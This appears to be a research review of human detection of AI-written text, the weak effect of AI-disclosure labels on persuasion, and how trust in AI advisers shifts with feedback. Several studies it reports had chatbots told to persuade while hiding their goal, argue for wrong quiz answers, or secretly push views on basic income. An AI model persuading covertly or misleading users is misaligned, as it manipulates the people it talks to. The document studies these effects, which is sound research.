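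Frequent chatbot users adapted faster. When they had to pick GPT-5's answer, they relied on punctuation and typing errors and told it apart from the person's answer better than other participants did. They had no advantage when they had to pick the person's answer, or when the model was GPT-4.

Other evidence on experience is mixed. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who often talked to chatbots, and Yan and colleagues found none for people who knew more about AI. The type of experience may explain the difference. Someone who edits AI drafts all day reads thousands of sentences that she knows a machine wrote, so she gets practice recognizing machine prose. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has less reason to notice how it writes. Editing also gives practice with a model's default style, which the persona in the Turing test replaced.

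Feedback can supply the same kind of practice. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers compared 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who were told the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't (d′ of roughly 0.55 and 0.19). The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial in the feedback group and didn't improve in the other group.

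The feedback also weakened participants' tendency to assume, wrongly, that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. It corrected misplaced confidence as well; without feedback, people did worse than chance on the answers they were most certain about.

Feedback helped people in Milička and colleagues' study but not in Jakesch and colleagues', perhaps because the models differed. Jakesch and colleagues used older models trained on thousands of real profiles in the same genre, so the text may have had few consistent patterns for readers to find. Milička and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was closer to an ordinary assistant and had a style of its own. If so, feedback teaches people to recognise one model's style, which a sender can avoid by using a different model or adding a style instruction. Milička and colleagues tested people on the same model in the same session, so their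 results don't show whether the skill transfers to other models or lasts.

Practice at spotting machine-written text seems to help only briefly when people aren't told the right answers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers couldn't distinguish news written by six language models from news written by people, and text from small open models was as hard to identify as text from GPT-4o. Readers' accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items but fell after about 30, and they increasingly answered "fake", which looks more like growing skepticism than discernment.

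Machines, meanwhile, have become excellent at detecting machine-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Gemini 4 Carbon, given a plain request and no special training, caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, which puts its d′ above 5. In 2024, GPT-4o performed close to chance. Current models' writing therefore still contains many tells that most readers miss.

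### Knowing the author is not knowing the truth

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a message, not whether the message is misleading, so detection is a good defence only where AI writes most of the misleading messages and few of the sound ones. Suppose AI wrote 60% of the misleading messages a person receives and 50% of the sound ones. If she recognised and rejected every AI message, her d′ for misleading messages would be just 0.25, and she would lose half of the sound ones. If AI wrote 90% of the misleading messages and 30% of the sound ones, the same policy would give her a d′ of 1.8.

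Detecting machine-written text helps readers most when the deception is about who the author is. A supposed trauma counsellor on Reddit or a suitor on a dating site loses all credibility once readers know that the account is a machine, but knowing that a machine wrote an argument about housing policy doesn't change whether the argument is sound.

Many texts also combine human and machine work. A charity worker may write an honest appeal and ask a model to polish it, while a propagandist may take a model's argument and rewrite it in his own words. A reader looking for machine prose would flag the charity worker's appeal but miss the propagandist's argument. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in human prose 98% of the time in a small sample, while the other leading closed models that Desai and colleagues tested did so between 30% and 80% of the time.

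The skilled minority can protect everyone else only if their warnings spread, much as a few employees can protect a company by reporting a phishing email. Customers already post warnings about machine-written books in Amazon reviews. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which studied these reviews, points out that they may reflect real recognition, mistaken suspicion or both. The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study confidently flagged half of the human-written articles as machine-written, so readers would need to know whose warnings to believe.

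Software can check text more cheaply than human readers can. Desai and colleagues put the cost of one leading model at $27 per thousand documents, under three cents each, compared with the $2 that Russell and colleagues paid per reader. A platform could run such checks on everything people post in public. In a private conversation no bystander sees the text, so the user would have to become suspicious before running the check herself.

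## Whether knowing the source is a machine weakens its effect

An honest label on a machine-written message weakens the message only if readers notice the label, believe it, think less of the source, and then give the argument less weight. In experiments, most people easily notice and believe the label, but few give the argument less weight.

### A labelled argument persuades about as well

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 survey of 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, read a message supporting it, and rated it again. The proposals were about geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others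 that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, whereas only 31% of people without a label thought a machine had written the message. But the label had almost no effect on persuasion. Support rose by 9.74 points on average across the three groups, and the AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). So the label could plausibly have reduced the increase by at most about 1.7 points. It also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

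The comparison with the human-expert label is slightly less clear. The AI label did worse by 1.04 points, which was not significant. Among people who believed their label, the gap was 1.82 points, with an interval that barely includes zero (−3.74 to 0.10), and older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one. People may therefore slightly prefer human experts. But the comparison with no label matters more for a labelling law, because human-written messages would usually have no label.

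The experiment gave the machine some advantages. The label called it an expert, and the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, with any factual errors corrected by hand. Gallegos and colleagues suspect this factual style explains the result and expect labels would matter more if models wrote more personal appeals.

*Just the Facts* (2026) indirectly supports this explanation. In its first study, of about 1,300 people, researchers varied the instructions given to an AI model that tried to reduce participants' belief in conspiracy theories through conversation. Telling the model not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments made it about 7 points less effective. None of the other variations made a detectable difference, even an instruction to be concise that halved the length of the replies. If people respond mainly to the evidence, a label that only identifies its source should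 have little effect.

### Why some studies do find a penalty

Several older studies found that people responded less favorably to messages labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human name. In another, people liked vaccine messages by GPT-3 less when they knew an AI had written them.

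These studies asked people to rate the message, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. People can take the author into account when they rate a message, so they may give a machine's message a lower rating even if it persuaded them just as much. The survey also describes a study in which people considered an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but rated its advice as highly as before and were equally willing to use it.

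Sampling may also explain some of the disagreement, since many studies rely on volunteers from online panels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better. The AI label made people think an article was less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

Knowing that a message comes from AI can also raise people's opinion of the source. Stanford University (2025) describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to a message they disagreed with if they thought it came from AI. They considered AI better informed and less biased than a person, and less intent on persuading them. *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* offers a related account, in which people see artificial agents as having no goals of their own and so think more about how an agent does something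 than why it does it.

If a machine seems to have no motive of its own, people may not look for one behind its message, as they would with a salesman. The campaign that writes the machine's instructions does have a motive, but the label "AI-generated" doesn't identify the campaign.

### Telling people what the machine is trying to do

Attitudes to AI have changed since 2024, and people now mostly encounter persuasive models in conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran a newer test, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. Each participant talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign for the policy and told it to persuade with facts without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

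One group saw no disclosure. A second saw an "AI-generated" card before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label, but its card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

| Disclosure | Shift in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

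The AI label again made no detectable difference, and an equivalence test ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who were shown it remembered it. A more likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98% to 99% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of those who were shown no label falsely remembered one.

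Participants in other experiments often couldn't identify an AI that was acting as a teammate or an introverted teenager, but nearly everyone can apparently recognize a chatbot writing in its ordinary style. Labeling such a chatbot therefore adds little information. That can't be the whole reason labels have a weak effect, though. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, most readers learned something new from the label, and it still didn't reduce persuasion.

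Revealing the instructions halved the shift. People who had read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. Orchinik and Rand's short warning had nearly the same result. Both fit the evidence on sponsored content, where disclosures that mention an intent to persuade have a larger effect than those that only name a category.

The card contained several pieces of information, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Reading that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose would put most people on guard, and a card that described an openly persuasive chatbot might do less. The effect could also fade as people get used to the card. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect depends on the campaign reporting its instructions truthfully. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, but a covert influence operation would not comply.

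People also discount a machine if they think it is politically biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short message saying that the model had this bias made it less persuasive. ChatGPT was correcting a misconception, so the suspicion helped people keep their mistaken beliefs. The instructions card may have a similar drawback, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test whether people who read it rejected more of the chatbot's false claims than of its true ones.

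### People argue less with a machine

Knowing that they are talking to a machine may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with his co-author Jung, in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Everyone talked to a language model instructed to argue against their initial view, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another human participant.

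People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They openly disagreed less, used fewer negations and words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Arguing back strengthens a person's view because she has to think of reasons for it.

Participants argued less because they saw little point in it. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Some said it couldn't really hold an opinion, and others thought its position was hard-coded. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they put less effort into arguing with a partner whose mind seems fixed.

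To test this explanation, the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded. People then argued with it more, and its advantage over the supposed human shrank. Giving people the explicit goal of persuading their partner had the same effect. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer, as one would expect if it came from a difference in how much people argued. These results show a mechanism, but Tomaino gives only the direction of the effects, not their size, so it is unclear how much the mechanism matters in an ordinary conversation.

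The one-way result fits well with the findings of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants also read a message they couldn't answer. Other experiments with live conversation are harder to reconcile with it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study of 955 people who discussed a conspiracy belief with GPT-4o. Their beliefs changed by about the same amount whether the researchers called their partner an AI or an "expert". In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind*, Goel describes research in which calling ChatGPT an AI didn't affect how well it corrected false beliefs, but calling it a human expert made it more persuasive.

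The studies used different comparisons, which could explain their different results. Tomaino's participants thought the human partner was someone like themselves, and people may enjoy arguing with a peer about exercise. An expert on conspiracy theories probably seems nearly as hard to persuade as a machine, and has more authority than a fellow participant. The topics also differ, because evidence can settle a disagreement about false beliefs but mostly can't settle one about the best time to exercise. An experiment could test both explanations by crossing the partner's supposed identity (peer, expert or AI) with the kind of question.

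An earlier debate experiment had a similar result to Tomaino's. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, people who believed their opponent was an AI changed their views more. This is only a correlation, and people may have decided their opponent was an AI after changing their views, perhaps because they preferred to think they had lost the argument to a machine.

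If Tomaino is right, a label that reads only "you are talking to an AI" could slightly reduce resistance among people who didn't already know. Adding that the AI could change its mind might restore some of that resistance, but the statement would have to be true, and a campaign chatbot with a fixed goal can't be persuaded to abandon it.

### Disapproving of the sender

People object to machine persuasion when researchers ask them about it directly. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch separated people's objections to persuasion from their objections to AI. In February and March 2026, they asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political or social issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue. The campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, through either a human campaigner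 or a chatbot.

The table shows the separate effects of persuasive intent and AI use on answers given on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a difference that was not significant.

| Outcome | Persuading: US | Persuading: UK | Using AI: US | Using AI: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* | −0.23 | 0.02* | −0.03* |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
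| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Persuasive intent mainly made people feel that their freedom to hold their own opinion was under threat. Using AI did this much less but reduced acceptability about as much. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think that people see a machine as the wrong kind of agent for political communication. An analysis they had not planned supports this, since using AI had a larger effect than persuasive intent on agreement that campaigns should not operate this way.

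Combining AI with persuasion was not especially objectionable, although the researchers had expected it to be because a machine might make persuasion seem more calculating. In the US, the negative effects of AI and persuasion added up. In the UK, they partly overlapped on four of the six outcomes, so adding AI to an already persuasive campaign did less extra damage. The negative effect of AI was generally larger among people who saw AI as risky. In the UK, the more people avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to take part with a chatbot relative to a human. This interaction was not significant in the US.

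The participants in this study imagined being contacted but never heard an argument, so the penalties measure disapproval of the practice, not resistance to persuasion. Someone can easily disapprove of the practice and still be persuaded. A homeowner may resent a cold call from an insurer but learn from it that her policy doesn't cover floods. Similarly, to resist an argument made of facts, a reader would have to doubt the facts themselves, and disliking the sender doesn't help her decide which ones to doubt.

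In the July experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, yet their views still moved 6.3 points in the direction the campaign wanted. Disapproval could give audiences some protection from parties or charities that depend on goodwill, because they may decide that using a chatbot isn't worth the damage to their reputation, but anonymous senders don't face that risk.

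### How labels affect messages without one

People's reaction to an AI label depends partly on what else they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If nearly everything carried an AI label, the label might stop affecting trust.

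When only some items in a feed carry labels, the lack of a label also influences how people judge an item. Earlier research on warnings for disputed content found an implied truth effect, in which people trust items without a warning more because other items have one. The effect persisted even when researchers explained to participants how the warnings worked.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested AI labels on images with 1,354 participants, who judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Half the images were AI-generated and half human-made, and half the claims with each kind of image were true. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims posted with them. But it also made people less likely to believe true claims posted with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims posted with human-made images, such as one suggesting that an unknown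 species had turned up in Chernobyl. Participants seem to have treated the lack of an AI label as evidence that a claim was true, which it wasn't. The study also cites research on headlines that found no such spillover, so the effect may depend on the format.

A hypothetical example shows when this side effect would outweigh the benefit. Suppose a label lowers belief in a false post by 10 percentage points, while seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in an unlabelled false post by 5. If s is the share of false posts that carry a label, the average change in belief is:

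−10s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 15s

Labeling 80% of false posts lowers average belief in them by 7 points, but labeling only 20% raises it by 2. The break-even point is one third, so a system that labels less than that could leave people believing more false posts than having no system.

Labels will probably be missing most often from dishonest senders' content, where they matter most. Many participants in the image study's focus groups expected dishonest users to leave the label off or strip out the data that identifies an image as AI-generated. Half said they would view labelled content more negatively, which gives people a reason to avoid the label. An honest charity that discloses its use of AI would then lose some credibility, and a fraudster's unlabelled content could seem more credible.

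Labels could say whether a post is likely to mislead instead of whether AI made it. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), both kinds of label have reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone have had little effect on whether people intend to engage with those posts. Labels that say a post is likely to mislead are better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation, but they are much harder to produce because somebody has to judge the content as well as trace its origin.

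European law has so far relied mostly on disclosing AI's involvement. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, though it doesn't prescribe a particular design. Gallegos and colleagues note that the Act also requires those who deploy AI-generated or manipulated content to label it. A separate EU regulation on political advertising goes further by requiring advertisers to identify political adverts, name the sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, explain how they chose the recipients. It doesn't cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a model for rules that would. Article 50 requires a campaign's chatbot to make clear that it is a machine, which nearly everyone in their experiment already knew.

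## How trust changes over repeated conversations with an AI

Even when a label shows people that they are talking to a machine, they still have to judge how far to trust it. They might learn this from experience, but most of the experiments described so far gave them little chance to, because each participant had only one conversation with an unfamiliar AI. Two studies have paired people repeatedly with the same adviser while it was sometimes or always wrong. In one, people gradually followed the AI less, but in the other, they learned nothing about its reliability unless somebody told them the right answers.

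### Ten questions with a paid persuader

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 people in the United States. 354 people acted as persuaders and 888 took the quiz, either alone (180), with a human persuader (354) or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (354). The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, and for each question the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus on top of a £5 fee.

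The table shows how often quiz takers chose the answer that their persuader wanted.

| Persuader | All questions | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 59.9% | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Some of the people who chose the wrong answer when Claude argued for it would have done so anyway, since quiz takers who worked alone were right only 70.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and rose to 82.4% when it argued for the right one. With human persuaders, the figures were 62.4% and 78.0%, so Claude both misled and helped quiz takers more than humans did.

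Claude's lead in compliance over the human persuaders began near 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, which leaves roughly 4 points by the tenth. Compliance with the human persuaders stayed flat. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second study of 559 people, where DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points above the first study's human persuaders and lost about 0.8 points per question.

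### Growing doubt or growing discernment

The decline came mostly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Compliance fell by 1.58 points per question there, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.45 points where it argued for the right one. People seemed to be learning to reject bad advice while still accepting good advice.

Much of that difference may come from where the two rates started. Almost everyone followed Claude when it was right, and a rate close to 100% moves less than one close to 50% when people become warier in general. We can check this with the measures from the start of this report, counting rejected wrong advice as a hit and rejected right advice as a false alarm. The figures below assume that compliance fell in a straight line around the averages in the first table.

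| | First question | Tenth question |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Claude when it was right | 91% | 87% |
| Followed Claude when it was wrong | 53% | 39% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The criterion moved about twice as far as d′. By this estimate, people mostly became more suspicious of everything Claude told them, and perhaps a little better at telling its good advice from its bad. The estimate is rough because it pools different people and questions, but it weakens the case that people learned discernment over the ten questions.

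Liu and colleagues also measured compliance after a quiz taker had probably noticed that the persuader was wrong. They used cases where the persuader argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. Afterward, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, and compliance with DeepSeek from 67.0% to 57.4%. Compliance with human persuaders barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

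People who are sure of one answer probably know more in general and so need less advice later, which would lower compliance without any loss of trust. But this should have lowered compliance with human persuaders too, so the comparison gives some reason to think that people did come to trust the AI less. The drop isn't fully separate evidence from the gradual decline, though, because catching the AI giving bad advice can only affect the questions that follow, and compliance with Claude was lower on later questions anyway.

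Another possibility is that people grew tired of how the AI wrote. Liu and colleagues found little sign that it reused words more than people did. In an average message, 44.5% of Claude's words had appeared in its earlier messages, compared with 43.4% for human persuaders, and the human share rose faster over the quiz. But a newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repeated turns of phrase and argument in Claude's side of the conversations and 3.1 in the human persuaders'. Readers who keep noticing the same move may start to see it as a tactic, which is the kind of persuasion knowledge described earlier. However, Claude wrote about five times as many words, so it had far more opportunity to repeat itself.

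Knowing that the partner was a machine doesn't seem to explain the decline. About 91% of the people paired with Claude recognised it as an AI, but about half of those paired with a human also thought their partner was an AI. The people who made this mistake showed no significant decline when their persuader argued for wrong answers. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that the decline came from how the AI behaved rather than from people's belief that it was an AI.

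Liu and colleagues preregistered the comparison between Claude and the human persuaders, but their analyses of changes over the quiz and the causes of those changes were exploratory. The decline is fairly believable because it appeared with two different models, but the explanations for it are better treated as hypotheses.

### Four experiments with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback directly. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth,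 it always argued against the participant's own answer.

Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question, grouped by how reliable the adviser had been on the first four. Of the third experiment's 420 participants, the table includes only the 203 who held conversations.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
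|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People followed the reliable adviser far more than the unreliable one when they got feedback, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 48% and 38% in the last row could easily have arisen by chance in groups this small, so it doesn't show that people preferred an adviser who was always wrong.

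The rates differ so much between experiments mainly because the fifth question was chosen differently. In the first two experiments, it was one the participant had been very unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Even so, 67% gave up their correct answer after the adviser had been right four times in a row. Feedback had accurately shown them that the adviser was reliable, which made it more dangerous the one time it misled them.

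The other half of the third experiment's participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message with the adviser's answer. Among those who got feedback, 25% followed this hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. A good record helped even an adviser that gave no reasons, which suggests that people were mainly learning how often the adviser was correct rather than building a relationship with it. Conversation was still more persuasive, with 42% of participants who talked with the adviser adopting its answer overall, compared with 17% of those who saw only the hint.

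People who were unsure of themselves trusted the adviser too much even when they got reliable feedback. In the first experiment, participants who had just seen the adviser get four out of four questions wrong rated its reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% still accepted its answer to the fifth. About 40% would have done so by chance, since people who are unsure of an answer often change it anyway. People can apparently judge an adviser to be bad and still find its next explanation convincing.

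Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an adviser started high and fell when feedback showed the adviser's errors. They had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good adviser. In the first experiment, 77% of participants deferred to an adviser who was right half the time when it first disagreed with them, and 54% did so by the fourth question. For an adviser who was always right, the rate had less room to rise, and it went from 80% to 95%.

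### Human advisers and the people who resisted

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Of the 386 participants, 263 made decisions and the rest gave advice. Across all five questions, the decision-makers ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Agreement with the AI was already higher on the first question, before either kind of adviser had a track record.

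People were more likely to adopt the AI's answer if it had a good record, but a human adviser's record made little difference. On the final question, 90% of people adopted the AI's answer if it had always been right before, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so treat its past errors as a better guide to its future accuracy. The human advisers also explained themselves badly. Even when the researchers had assigned them the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One told a partner that helium made a balloon "defy gravity". People who hear such explanations may well put the adviser's correct answers down to luck. Whatever the reason, the result fits the quiz by Liu and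 colleagues, where catching a persuader out reduced later compliance only if the persuader was an AI. Trust in AI seems to start higher than trust in a stranger and to change more when people get evidence of the adviser's reliability.

In the first three experiments, people who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but were no better at resisting the adviser. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard, did resist better. The adviser's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase on that scale. This small effect narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing several traits, but the effect on changes in confidence remained significant.

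Confidence also made people harder to persuade, especially when they were right. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations with AI advisers and estimated that the AI would win over 82% of people who were right but only 50% sure, and 60% of those who were right and 90% sure. Among people who were wrong, the same rise in confidence lowered the estimate only from 83% to 77%. So firmly held knowledge gives people some discernment. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and people tend to ask an AI about things they aren't sure of.

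### Why one study found learning without feedback

Liu and colleagues gave participants no feedback during the quiz and showed them the correct answers only in a debriefing at the end. Participants still followed the AI less as the quiz went on. Taken at face value, this contradicts the finding that people need feedback to learn.

However, people who already know an answer can tell without feedback that an adviser is wrong, and many of the quiz questions were easy. One asked whether the author of *1984* was called Orwell or Orchard, and another asked whether Ernest Hemingway or Joshua Roberts wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*. Participants who worked alone got 70% of the answers right. If people either know an answer or guess, this group knew about 40% of the answers and guessed half of the other 60% correctly. An average quiz contained five attempts to mislead, so a typical participant could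 have recognised about two of them for certain.

The participants in the other study had almost no such advantage. They got 49% of the initial questions right in the first two experiments, about what they would have got by guessing. Jones and colleagues also chose the first four questions so that each person had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An adviser who was always right and one who was always wrong therefore each agreed with the participant on two questions and disagreed on two. A participant who judged the advisers by her own beliefs would have given both the same score. The only remaining clue was the quality of the arguments, which evidently didn't help participants tell the advisers apart.

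This is a harsh test, because in ordinary life people are usually right when they feel sure. Still, participants seem to have noticed a difference between the advisers. In the second experiment, on early questions where the adviser disagreed with them, they gave in to the always-wrong adviser 53% of the time and to the always-right one 83% of the time. But they followed both equally on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to dismiss the adviser.

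These experiments also could not have detected a small amount of learning. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 13 points for the comparison in the second experiment and about 20 points in the third. The experiments could have missed a loss of trust as large as the 12-point drop in the quiz, and certainly a drop of one point per question. The quiz takers also had more questions to learn from and could win a bonus for accuracy, whereas Jones and colleagues did not pay for right answers.

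The two studies are compatible if people learn from errors they can recognise, either because someone points them out or because they already know the right answer. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same unreliable adviser and independently varying how hard the questions are and whether people get feedback. If the explanation is right, feedback should matter much less when the questions are easy.

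It also suggests that learning will fail outside the laboratory when people don't soon find out they were wrong. Someone who clicks on a link in a phishing test is told quickly, but a person who takes bad advice about a pension may not find out for decades. Until then, she can judge the advice only by what she already knows, and she probably asked because she knew little.

### Four weeks with the same AI

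Both studies held all their conversations in one session, whereas Talk2AI, a project based at the University of Trento, spread them over four weeks. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly ten-turn conversations with one of four language models. Each person discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and kept the same topic and model throughout. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

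People who started out strongly convinced mostly stayed that way, and large changes in conviction between sessions were rare. Reports of having changed one's opinion varied much more. People can evidently feel that a conversation has influenced them while keeping their original position.

Because of the study's design, stable convictions are weak evidence of resistance. The first rating came after the first conversation, so the ratings can't show how far that conversation had already moved people. In the debate experiments, one conversation was enough for a large shift. Everyone also talked to a model, so there was no comparison group to show how convictions would have changed otherwise. For the first three turns, participants could pick ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which would encourage doubt in anyone. Only 814 of the roughly 2,500 people originally invited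 completed all four sessions, so the sample may favour people who enjoy such conversations.

The researchers also didn't vary how accurate the models were, so if trust had fallen over the month, nobody could have said whether it fell because the models deserved less trust.

In the study, people who trusted language models more reported more opinion change, as did people with a higher need for cognition. The second result seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues, who found that the same trait protected people. But a participant who abandoned a right answer about physics had made a mistake, whereas one who reconsidered climate policy may simply have listened to the argument. People who enjoy thinking may be better at resisting bad arguments and more open to good ones, which would make them more discerning rather than more skeptical. The studies also measured influence differently, since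 one recorded what people chose and the other asked them how much their opinions had changed.

Familiarity can make an AI less appealing without making people trust its advice less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people who talked to AI systems for a month. At first, they found systems that tried to build a relationship more engaging and likeable than those that avoided one. This appeal faded with exposure, but their ratings of the systems' helpfulness stayed stable.

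The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views of basic income, offers only weak evidence on whether people learn to resist persuasion. By one measure, 70% of the third of users who gave the chatbot the most openings to raise the subject heard at least one of its arguments, compared with 18% of the third who gave it the fewest. The effect on opinions did not rise with this exposure. The more exposed users may have become harder to persuade, but the overall effect was so small that an increase would have been difficult to detect, and people who often talk about jobs and money may differ from the rest in other ways.

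Most of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had gone months later, but this shouldn't count as learned resistance. People whose opinions drifted back may have forgotten the arguments and be just as easy to persuade again. To test for resistance, researchers would have to bring people back for a second conversation and see whether it moved them less than the first.

### How hidden errors slow the loss of trust

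A simple model shows how much it matters whether people discover an AI's errors. Suppose a user estimates how often an AI is right by keeping count. Statisticians describe such an estimate with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), in which a and b work like remembered numbers of right and wrong answers. Her average estimate, which we can call her trust, is:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

A user's trust in an AI can be modeled as the mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution, a ÷ (a + b), where each right answer adds 1 to a and each wrong one adds 1 to b. If she starts at Beta(8, 2), as if she remembered eight right answers and two wrong ones, her trust is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. On a question with two possible answers, advice she trusts at 0.50 is no more useful to her than a coin flip. If the AI now gets everything wrong and she notices every time, her trust falls to 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50 after six errors and 8 ÷ 17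 = 0.47 after seven.

If she discovers only one failure in five and doesn't account for the rest, she still needs to see seven failures, but the AI will have made about 35 on average by then. There is an 80% chance that the actual number falls between 21 and 51.

Taking no account of the rest may be too generous an assumption. Advice that causes no visible trouble can easily pass for good advice. If she counts every undiscovered failure as a success, then after n wrong answers she has recorded 0.2n failures and 0.8n successes on average, and her trust is:

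(8 + 0.8n) ÷ (10 + n) = 0.80

The answer is 0.80 whatever the value of n, so on average her trust never falls at all.

| Wrong answers so far | 0 | 7 | 20 | 35 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
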